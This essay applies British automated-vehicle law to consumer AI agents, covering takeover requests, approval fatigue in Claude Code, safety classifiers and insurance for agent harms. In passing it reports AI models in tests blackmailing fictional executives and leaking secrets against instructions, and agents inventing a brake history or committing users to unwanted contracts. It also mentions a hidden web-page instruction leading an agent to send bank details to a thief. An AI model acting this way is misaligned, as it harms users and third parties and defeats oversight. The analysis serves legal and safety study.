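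A standard for booking flights would not be hard to write. A careful person gets the passenger, the date and the full price right, and doesn't lie. People agree much less on how a careful person argues with an energy company. One might threaten to complain to the ombudsman on the first day and another might wait six months, and neither would be incompetent. An agent that does both jobs would need two standards, and more for the other tasks its users give it.

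Self-driving features are also authorised for particular locations and circumstances. Under section 4 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car may have more than one authorised feature if each amounts to "a distinct capability". A regulator could try to approve a general-purpose agent in the same way, for travel bookings and not for tenancy disputes. But machine learning models, as the Law Commission points out, are not tied to a single task. A conversation that starts with a flight can move on to a hotel and then to an email asking the user's manager for the Friday off, without the user activating a separate feature.

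An agent's surroundings are also less stable than a car's. Roads change, but a travel company may redesign its website overnight to sell memberships, and an agent that handled last month's version well might tick a new box on this month's.

A developer also cannot rely on instructions to keep an agent within limits. In 2025 the Law Commission described tests in which a leading developer gave 16 AI models access to email and sensitive information at an invented company. Some blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets, even when told not to. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows a different weakness. Anthropic's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms, and any list of forbidden acts will omit those its author did not think of. For cars, the Act instead lists where a feature may drive itself. The equivalent for agents would be a payment card with a low limit, or a browser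 that opens only five approved sites. Either would work even if the agent misunderstood or ignored its instructions.

Finally, everyone has to know when the machine's share of the work begins and ends. The Act therefore requires each authorisation to state how the feature is engaged and disengaged. Under older law, which has no such rule, courts decide whether somebody is "in charge" of a vehicle as a matter of fact and degree. In *DPP v Watkins*, the court held that an owner or recent driver starts out in charge, so a court must decide whether she has since given up charge, and it can matter whether she has a key that fits the ignition.

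A court could face a similar inquiry with an agent. Its user might give it a task on Monday, correct it on Tuesday and forward it an email on Thursday, which the agent then treats as a new instruction. Deciding when the task ends is no easier. A car does nothing more once it is parked, but the traveller's discount club keeps charging her £4 a month long after her flight has landed.

### Agents that do one job

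Interface left open what would correspond, in an agent's work, to steering, accelerating and braking. There is a reasonable answer for a narrow enough agent, such as one that only pays household bills, to companies its user has already approved, up to £150 at a time. The agent controls the timing and amount of each payment, and it does this properly if the right company gets the right sum on time. The list of companies and the £150 cap are its approved conditions. The user engages the agent by approving the list and disengages it by withdrawing the list. If the gas bill doubles to £180, the agent has to stop. The user would still be responsible for choosing the companies and keeping enough money in the account, much as a user-in-charge is still responsible for tolls and insurance.

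A booking agent would need more rules, but they could be written. They could confine it to a fixed set of travel sites and require it to ask for an exact date, count every future charge towards the price, and make no statement about the traveller that she had not confirmed. Under these rules, the agent would have asked the Lisbon traveller which Friday she meant, then correctly, if disappointingly, reported that it could find nothing under £200.

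Most of the parts needed for such a division already existed in 2025. Interface noted that earlier agents reached the outside world only through approved connections and websites, and it suggested that more autonomous ones could have limits on where they act, approval of their plans and sign-off for transactions. A user who signs off every payment is doing part of the work herself, so her agent can't safely be left alone overnight. Spending caps and site limits suit an unattended agent better because they don't need her to be present. But they don't show how often the agent makes mistakes within those limits, such as getting a date wrong, and a regulator would want to know that before telling users they needn't check its work.

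A tool that could only buy listed conference tickets could not have agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship while Sebastian Heyneman slept, but it also could not have got him a speaking slot. The bicycle agent worked on one marketplace with a clear minimum price, but nothing limited what it could tell buyers. Its developer could limit this by letting it state only facts that the seller had typed in, and making it tell buyers that it would ask him about anything else.

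Whether an agent is narrow in this sense depends on more than its training or its name. The Law Commission describes how companies adapt general models to particular tasks by training them further, but a model adapted for travel may still be able to do many other things. A "travel assistant" with an unrestricted browser and its user's email password is still a general-purpose agent. A regulator would therefore do better to look at which accounts, websites and money the finished product can access.

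## Whether an ordinary user can take over when asked

Even an agent that only pays household bills will sometimes have to stop and ask, for example when the gas bill doubles and exceeds the agent's £150 limit. The user must then decide about something she wasn't watching. A user-in-charge is in a similar position when the car issues a transition demand. She can lose her immunity if she doesn't respond, so section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to make rules that give her a fair chance to do so.

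### Noticing an alert and watching for trouble

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission distinguished between monitoring a car and being receptive to its alerts. They used an example from SAE International, in which a person becomes aware of a ringing telephone without having monitored it. A user-in-charge has to be receptive to alerts, but the car must be safe even if she never looks up.

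The Law Commissions recommended that the user-in-charge should not have to monitor the driving, because people are bad at watching a system they aren't operating. They can get worse at it as the system becomes more reliable. Supervision is most dangerous when a system fails often enough to matter but too rarely to keep anyone alert. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. That operator's job was to watch the road, and someone whose AI agent is working in the background has much less reason to keep watching.

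The German rule on "obvious circumstances", which the commissions rejected, requires more of the user. The driver of a highly automated car may turn away from the traffic, but according to an account published by the Bundestag (the German parliament), she must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, so that she can retake control without delay. When the upper house considered the law in 2017, the examples of obvious circumstances included important road signs and bad weather. But someone reading a novel is unlikely to notice a sign or the car's failure to respond to it.

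The French duty requires the user to take over immediately, and it covers emergency vehicles as well as orders from traffic officers. Australia's National Transport Commission proposed a slightly less strict duty to respond to emergency vehicles and mechanical failures without "undue delay". A user can't know in advance how much delay a court would consider undue.

The British commissions had "grave reservations" about all these duties. They suspected that lawmakers might choose the events a user must respond to based on what the car couldn't handle, rather than what a distracted person could handle. The user would then take the blame for gaps in the software. Under the commissions' own rule, the user has to take over only after a proper demand. She should still deal with a fire inside the car, because that isn't driving.

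The British rule would suit agents too. Developers could easily put a German-style duty in their terms, requiring users to step in whenever something has obviously gone wrong. The bicycle seller might then be at fault for ignoring a phone that buzzed with buyers' messages all evening. Under the British approach, the developer would be responsible if the agent failed to detect that it needed the seller's help. That matters here because the agent never asked him about the brakes.

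### A request the user can notice and understand

The first of the Act's five requirements for a transition demand is that anyone who could legally be a user-in-charge can perceive it. The commissions wanted the car to use vibrations as well as lights and sounds, because about one person in six has a hearing impairment, which doesn't stop them driving. Everyone who responded on this point agreed that people with impaired hearing should be able to act as users-in-charge.

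A user can easily miss an agent's request if her phone is silenced or the message goes to spam. A developer could reduce this risk by asking her to choose a channel for alerts and acknowledge a test alert before the agent starts work. If she doesn't acknowledge it, the agent shouldn't begin a task that might need her.

In a car, noticing the demand is nearly enough, because the user holds a driving licence and knows what to do next. The demand can be very short: in one simulator study, the dashboard showed a red steering wheel and the words "Please take over!" The user of an AI agent has passed no equivalent test. If a woman hands over a dispute about her gas bill because she can't follow the tariff, a message that only asks her to take over won't help her much. If the energy company has offered £90 to settle, she needs to know what she would be giving up and why the agent could not determine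 whether to accept.

Driving rules also assume that the person behind the wheel meets a minimum standard of eyesight and fitness. Nobody checks whether an agent's user is confused, very young or unable to read English well. The Department for Transport has asked whether a transition demand should vary with the user, and whether different makes of car should use a standard design. Both questions probably matter more for agents. A household may use several agents, and someone who has learned that a red button cancels a payment in one app might press a red button in another and confirm a payment by mistake.

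### How long a person needs

The transition period must also be long enough, but the commissions didn't recommend a particular figure. Some reviews had found the United Nations minimum of ten seconds adequate, but a study for the government found no single accepted time. Some respondents doubted that users could ever safely take over a moving vehicle without a much longer warning. Others wanted a shorter warning when somebody on the road was in danger. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested basing the period on what users would typically be doing, such as eating, texting or watching a film.

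Research since then hasn't settled the matter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover took 2.72 seconds, although averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 cases, gave an average of only 1.14 seconds.

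Ten seconds may be less generous than it looks from these averages, which measure the time until the driver's first deliberate action, such as pushing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. She may brake before she understands what is happening. Some drivers also take much longer than average, so a period based on the average would be too short for the people who most need help. Much of this research uses simulators, which can give quite different results from real cars.

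A user's activity before the request also affects how they take over. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, put 32 people in a simulator and found that doing a variety of things and switching between them often significantly affected how they took over. Most people with a free hour in a car would probably behave like this, so an experiment that gives everyone one fixed task may be a poor guide to how long users need to take over.

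Liang and colleagues found that drivers do better when a warning leaves them some time to spare, but that results get worse if the warning period is unnecessarily long. A driver may take a very early warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a margin.

Some cars give almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars reached the limits of their steering systems and left their lanes. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before crossing the line, and the other 0.47 seconds. Very few people could respond in that time, and a law that blamed them for failing would only protect the manufacturer.

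A user-in-charge must stay awake, so research on sleep is more relevant to people who leave an agent running overnight. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people in a simulator chances to sleep for 20, 40 or 60 minutes while the car drove, then 30 seconds to take over. Participants made more driving errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep than when they had been awake. Their hearts beat faster, but their brain activity still showed signs of sleep.

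The study was small, and the participants had slept only about four hours the night before, which may have strengthened the effect. Still, it suggests that a loud alarm can make someone anxious without making them alert. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty.

A user rarely has to answer an agent's request within ten seconds, which gives her an advantage over a driver. How long she needs depends mostly on the decision. The bicycle seller could have answered a question about his brakes while half asleep, because he knew the answer. If Sebastian Heyneman's agent had woken him to ask permission to promise 24,000 francs in Davos, he would have needed time to read the terms and work out whether he could pay.

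A user may need even longer to take over an old task. Someone whose agent has argued with an energy company for three weeks may have to read 40 emails to find out what the agent has conceded. A summary would help, but if the agent writes it, the summary may repeat the agent's mistake. The bicycle agent would probably have reported that it had answered a question about the brakes, and the seller would have had no reason to look further. A request to take over should therefore link to the messages that led to it, and quote any statement the agent has made on the user's behalf that she hasn't confirmed.

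### Waiting without causing harm

The other three requirements are that the car drives safely while it waits, alerts the user again when time runs out, and copes if she doesn't respond.

A substantial minority of respondents to the commissions thought that stopping in lane wasn't enough. They wanted a car to count as self-driving only if it could get out of the traffic before stopping. The commissions thought this unrealistic because some British motorways use every lane for traffic, so even a human driver can't always find a safe place to stop. They left regulators free to require more, and wanted each company to disclose how likely its users were to miss a demand to take over.

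An agent can often wait more safely than a car. A car on a motorway is moving at 70 mph when its user is told to take over, whereas an unsent email does no harm. If the bicycle agent had waited until morning to reply about the brakes, the worst likely result would have been an impatient buyer.

Other tasks are harder to interrupt. Suppose the traveller asks her agent to move her Lisbon flight to the following Friday. The agent cancels the old ticket, finds that the new one costs £60 more than she allowed, and stops to ask. She now has no flight, and the fare may rise while she sleeps. The agent should have found the new fare and asked her about it before cancelling anything. She would then have kept her old ticket overnight, and the only risk would have been a rise in the new fare. Although a developer can't make every task safe to interrupt, it can make the agent ask before any step that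 would make waiting risky.

Such steps may be rare in some kinds of work. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, but almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo many changes. The proportion could be much higher for consumer agents. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and an agent selling a bicycle spends most of its time sending messages.

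If the user doesn't answer in time, the agent should usually do nothing, or tell the other side that there is no agreement until she confirms. It should never treat silence as approval. It should then tell her that the time has run out and what it did. A self-driving car that gets no response has to slow down and stop, so it would make little sense to let an agent buy a ticket when its user hasn't answered.

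### How often people catch a dangerous request

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which was designed to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143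 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A developer that asks for approval 40 times a day could therefore expect little protection from the later requests, even if each one gave the user a real choice.

The testers in the experiment weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to switch its default to a mode with far fewer requests. But the testers were professionals using a tool made for their kind of work, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. Ordinary consumers probably wouldn't do much better with requests they understood less well.

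Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain kinds of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users had seen the requests and decided they weren't worth the interruption, so the product's offer to ask them hardly makes them careful supervisors.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent, but it doesn't clearly make them better at reading its requests. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks they had stopped checking every step and started intervening when something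 went wrong.

This seems plausible, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start. It also depends on the user being there. Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so many of these users may still have been at their desks. The bicycle seller was asleep, so he couldn't have interrupted the agent however experienced he was.

Better design may help more than experience. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for requests for individual permissions. The two figures aren't a fair test of attention, because users may have rejected some plans because they preferred another approach rather than because they saw a danger. Even so, people seem to think harder about a question about the result they want. Someone booking a holiday would probably read "two flights and four nights for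 £720" more carefully than 30 requests to open a web page.

An agent can also decide when to ask. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The figures also don't count the times it should have asked but didn't, which was the bicycle agent's mistake.

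Anthropic's main solution was to stop asking users about most actions. In its auto mode, separate software checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. This software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Another 110 would have got past both.

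Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the people who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work. Together with the experiment, though, it is good evidence that the old approval requests were a weak safeguard.

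Good requests still matter in auto mode. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. She then has to judge an agent that has just attempted several actions the software blocked as dangerous. She may have paid little attention until then, so the request needs to explain much more than a routine one.

Consumers increasingly depend on the same approach. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's published test figures cover only coding. Consumers might do worse than programmers when an agent asks about access to an account, but better when it asks about their own lives, since most people know which Friday they want to travel and whether they are students. Researchers would have to test consumers on such requests to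 find out.

### What would make a request fair

Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon flight had stopped before paying and asked, "Apply available discounts?" If the traveller tapped "yes", her approval should count for very little, because she couldn't have known that she was joining a club for a year or claiming to be a student.

A fair request would contain:

- the full date of the flight and the airline
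- the £195 price, and the £4 a month she would owe for at least a year
- the fact that the price depends on her being a student, which the agent hasn't confirmed
- the time by which she must answer, and what will happen if she doesn't
- a way to refuse, change the instructions or ask for more information.

The request would also have to reach the traveller through a working channel that she had agreed to use, and she couldn't already have received dozens of others that evening. She would need enough time to read it and check anything she doubted, and the agent would have to leave her affairs in a safe state while it waited. These conditions closely match those for a transition demand. The main addition is that the request must explain the problem, because a driver can see what is wrong by looking at the road, while the traveller may know only what the agent shows her.

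If she was awake and ignored such a request, it would be fair for her, rather than the developer, to bear the cost if the fare rose to £260 in the meantime. But her silence shouldn't commit her to the £195 ticket. If she was clearly asked whether she was a student and falsely said yes, she would be responsible for that statement.

A request that arrives while the user is asleep should be treated differently, because a developer that offers an agent for overnight work is telling users they can sleep while it runs. Unless she agreed to be woken, missing a deadline at four in the morning shouldn't count against her. The developer could hold the request until she wakes up, or have an operator handle it within limits she had set. If neither was possible, the agent should have asked her before she went to bed or declined that part of the job.

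The developer should have to show that its requests work, just as the commissions expected a car company to justify the length of its transition period. It could test them on people like its customers, including some who are tired, disabled or unfamiliar with the subject, and measure how many understood what they were approving. If most participants approved a dangerous request, the developer could hardly argue later that a customer should have refused it.

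## Who would compensate people harmed by an agent

Even if a court found a developer's request for approval unfair, the person harmed would still need somebody to compensate them. After a crash caused by a self-driving car, an insurer will usually pay under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. This does not depend on the user-in-charge's immunity. A law that gave users of AI agents the same immunity without requiring insurance would protect them from prosecutions that few of them face, but would not compensate the people their agents harm.

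### The insurer pays first

Section 2 makes the insurer liable if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself and somebody suffers damage as a result. The injured person has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect.

The 2018 Act also lets the person in the driving seat claim for her own injuries, treating her more like a passenger than a driver. A driver who causes an ordinary crash has nobody to sue for her injuries.

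An insurer can't use a clause in the policy to avoid this liability, except that it may refuse to pay an insured person who made software alterations that the policy prohibits, or who failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. If the accident hurts somebody outside the policy, the insurer still has to pay them. It can then recover the money from the person who altered the software or failed to install the update, as far as the policy allows.

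Under section 3, the insurer pays less if the injured person was partly to blame. Courts normally work out such reductions by comparing the two sides' fault, but here the insurer has done nothing wrong and a car can't be at fault. Section 6 therefore treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. A law on agents could use almost the same rule.

The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting it start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate to do so. A user who mistakenly switches the feature on in the wrong place keeps her criminal immunity, but she might get no compensation for her own injuries. Her lawyer would argue that the car was part of the cause because it started driving itself anyway.

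Once the insurer and the injured person have settled the amount, section 5 of the 2018 Act lets the insurer claim from anyone else who was liable to that person. The insurer gets no better rights than the victim had, so if the victim could have won against the carmaker only by proving negligence, the insurer must prove it too. The Act therefore doesn't make it easier to establish who was responsible, but that task falls to an insurer with lawyers and engineers, and the victim doesn't have to wait for the answer.

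The legal scholar Goudkamp considers Part 1 of the 2018 Act by far the most significant British development so far on civil liability for automated vehicles. It has been in force since 21 April 2021, while the sections on the user-in-charge are not yet in force. But nobody in Britain has yet been a user-in-charge, so there is little experience of how quickly insurers will pay.

### The speeding car and the van

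Suppose the car that missed the temporary speed limit hits the van, and the van driver's broken wrist, lost wages and repairs come to £20,000. One of his brake lights wasn't working, and the two sides agree that he was a quarter to blame. The car's insurer pays him £15,000, and nobody has to find out first why the car missed the sign.

The woman with the paperback has strained her neck, and the insurer pays for that as well. The 2018 Act doesn't require the insurer to pay for her car or for the laptop that broke on the back seat, because it excludes the vehicle itself and property in the insured person's custody. She would need other insurance for those.

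The insurer then tries to recover the money from someone else. Interface overstates the 2018 Act when it describes it as protecting users from civil claims, because section 2 leaves the liability of everyone but the insurer unchanged. In practice, she is unlikely to have to pay. The van driver has already been compensated, and the insurer would have to show that she was careless to read a book when the law allowed it.

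The company responsible for the software is a better target for the insurer. The insurer could argue that the company tested the car badly on roadworks, or that the car was a defective product. If the insurer wins, the company bears the cost. Otherwise the insurer does, and presumably passes it on in premiums. If the insurer recovers more than it paid the van driver, he gets the difference.

None of these payments depends on the immunity. Without the immunity, the state could prosecute the woman for speeding, but the van driver would still get his £15,000. If Parliament kept the immunity and repealed the 2018 Act, he would have to prove a claim against someone, and the only person in the car had been lawfully reading. The regulator might order the company to pay him through a redress notice, but it wouldn't have to.

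### Harms that a motor policy would miss

The man who bought the bicycle is in a much worse position than the van driver. Motor insurance is compulsory, and a number plate can be traced to a registered keeper, but nobody has to insure or register an agent before using it. The buyer may not even know that an agent wrote to him about the brakes. Interface points out that people who don't realise they are dealing with an agent may be unable to hold anyone accountable for it.

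Compulsory insurance on the motor model would help him, because the 2018 Act covers death, personal injury and damage to property. It wouldn't help with most of the other mistakes in these examples. The traveller whose agent booked 14 nights instead of four owes the hotel an extra £1,000 without any injury or damage to property. Sebastian Heyneman's trouble in Davos was an unwanted contract. Interface gives a lost job opportunity as another example of purely financial harm, and also expects agents to cause more tangible losses, such as incorrect purchases.

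Unlike a crash, which destroys something, an unwanted contract such as a mistaken hotel booking mostly moves money from one person to another. If the traveller notices in time and the hotel can resell the room, cancelling costs almost nothing. Giving people a right to cancel an unattended agent's purchases within a short period might be cheaper than insuring those purchases, though it would be hard on a hotel that had turned other guests away.

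### Product liability in the UK

Without an insurer to pay first, someone harmed by an agent might claim under product liability law, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if the producer took reasonable care. In Great Britain the main statute is the Consumer Protection Act 1987. SCL reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks this strict liability typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. It would cover a household robot but probably not an app that sells bicycles, even if both ran on the same model.

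The bicycle's buyer would then have to show that somebody was at fault or had misled him. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that when nobody is at fault, the person who suffered the loss generally bears it. It may be hard to hold the developer of the underlying model liable, even in negligence. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for later harms they couldn't have foreseen. But an invented service record is a foreseeable kind of mistake, so this shouldn't protect the developer much in the bicycle case.

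The law may change. The terms of reference in the Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025) describe the 1987 Act as no longer fit for purpose, partly because of AI. According to the Law Commission's project page, *Product liability*, a consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow in late 2027. Parliament would still have to legislate, so new rules before 2028 seem unlikely.

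The provisional proposals would treat software and AI systems as products, whether bought on a disc or downloaded, and allow compensation for destroyed or corrupted data. If proof was exceptionally difficult, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the defendant showed otherwise. The bicycle's buyer might well need that presumption, since the developer holds the log and he has only the messages. Another proposal would let claimants sue online marketplaces and the UK representatives of foreign producers, which could help if the developer had no British office.

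The traveller would gain nothing from this. The 1987 Act covers personal injury and some damage to property, and the Law Commission's key proposals don't include purely financial loss. Apart from any claim under her contracts, she could sue for negligence, but English courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on responsibility for protecting the claimant from it.

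In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among ten gaps in the rules on AI. Ministers have also promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to Martin's report on the October Budget, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (2026). The consultation could matter to someone whose agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page and sends her bank details to a thief. But ministers haven't decided whether to create a right to sue or only new duties for software companies.

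### What the EU directive adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) already does most of what the Law Commission proposes. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. It doesn't bind Britain, but a British developer that sells agents in France or Germany will have to take it into account.

The directive treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Whether a product is defective depends on the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Several of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, are especially relevant to agents. Under these recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A warning can't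 make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer couldn't rely on telling users that AI makes mistakes.

Foreseeable use also includes reasonable misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration. For agents, this should make it harder for a developer to blame a user who approved a request without reading it after dozens of others that evening.

The bicycle's buyer would still face a dispute over what caused his injuries. The directive excludes information as such, so a false sentence in an e-book doesn't make the e-book a defective product. The developer might argue that its agent, like the e-book, only supplied a false sentence. The better answer is that the agent did more than store information, because it invented a claim to answer a stranger, and the directive covers damage that software causes when it runs. A court would have to settle the point.

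Financial loss is a much clearer obstacle. Under the directive, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't by themselves create liability, though other laws may provide compensation. The table compares four harms. Because the 2018 Act doesn't apply to agents, its column shows only whether each harm would fit the Act's definition of damage.

| Harm from an agent | 2018 Act's definition of damage | 1987 Act now | EU directive |
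|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer hurt after trusting a false claim about brakes | Fits | Injury counts, but an app probably isn't a product | Injury counts, and software is a product |
| Only copy of the family photographs deleted | Doesn't fit | Probably not covered | Covered if the loss is material |
| Fourteen hotel nights booked instead of four | Doesn't fit | Not covered | Not covered |
| Medical letter sent to the wrong person | Doesn't fit | Not covered | Not covered by itself |

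The person whose medical letter went astray would have to claim under data protection law. It is uncertain how much that would help them in Britain, because the UK Supreme Court has taken a case on whether modest distress from a data breach is enough for compensation, according to Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims*.

### Insurance for agents

Interface proposes specialised insurance that would compensate victims promptly and then let insurers recover the money from whoever was responsible. This would help mainly because most losses from consumer agents will be too small for victims to sue over. Few people would take a developer to court for £1,000, and IPPR's *Empowering people to hold tech accountable* argues that British court procedure already obstructs people who try to sue technology companies. An insurer with 5,000 similar claims would have good reason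 to sue and the money to do it.

The proposal is only a sketch, however. Interface doesn't name an insurer willing to sell such a policy, estimate its cost, or settle who would have to buy one.

Insurance against ordinary mistakes looks affordable. As an invented example, if one booking in 5,000 goes wrong and costs £200 to put right, the insurer needs 4p a booking before its own expenses. But agents that share a model also share its faults. If an update makes them misread dates and 50,000 travellers book the wrong week in one night, the insurer owes £10 million at the same £200 each. Self-driving cars that share software carry some of the same risk, although a shared fault would probably produce far fewer claims in one night. An insurer of agents would also have a short claims history to work from, and each new model would make that history less useful. Compulsory insurance wouldn't solve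 this, because if no insurer would sell it, nobody could lawfully use an agent.

Insurers would also find it harder to know when to pay. They can inspect a dented van, but they can't easily tell whether a traveller who denies authorising a booking is being honest. If they paid such claims without question, users would have an incentive to blame the agent for purchases they regretted.

A policy could avoid much of this by covering users only for mistakes that an insurer can verify from the log, such as a payment above a limit the user had set, or a booking for a date other than the one she typed. A booking for fourteen nights instead of four would qualify if she had typed "four", but a noisy room wouldn't. The traveller whose agent booked the wrong "next Friday" would probably get nothing either, which is harsh, but no insurer could tell from the log which Friday she meant. Strangers should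 have wider cover, because they never chose to use the agent and can't set its limits.

The second half of Interface's proposal, in which the insurer recovers the money, depends on the liability rules. If the insurer inherits only the victim's rights, as under the 2018 Act, it will often recover nothing. The traveller has no product liability claim for her £1,000, in Britain or under the EU directive, so the insurer wouldn't have one either. The cost would fall on whoever paid the premium, and if that was the user, the developer would have little reason to make its agent safer.

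It would be better to make the developer buy the policy, or the licensed operator if the law required an operator. A company whose agents kept booking the wrong dates would pay a higher premium, even if nobody could prove a case against it. The company would pass part of the cost on to users in the product's price, but users would pay less for an agent that made fewer mistakes.

This would also suit agents built by several companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that powerful AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the often weaker organisations that deploy their systems. If a small firm that sells a booking agent has agreed to cover the model developer's losses, an insurer's successful claim against the developer could bankrupt the small firm. Parliament could prevent that by limiting such agreements, or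 by making the model's developer pay part of the premium.

Developers could instead promise to compensate users themselves, but the value of that promise would depend on its wording. Refunding a £20 subscription would do little for someone who owes a hotel £1,000. An indemnity, a promise to cover other people's claims against the user, might protect the bicycle seller, but not if it covered only copyright disputes. A developer could also withdraw a voluntary promise when claims rose, which is when users would most need it.

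Some victims would still have no policy to claim on. Britain's motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. An agent running on somebody's laptop could easily be both uninsured and untraceable. The EU directive wouldn't help much if the model was free, open-source and released outside any business, because it exempts such software. It does let countries set up separate compensation schemes. A fund for agents would need contributions from developers whose own products were insured, and they could reasonably object to paying for harm caused by software they hadn't made, although insured motorists already help pay for harm caused by uninsured and untraced drivers through their premiums.
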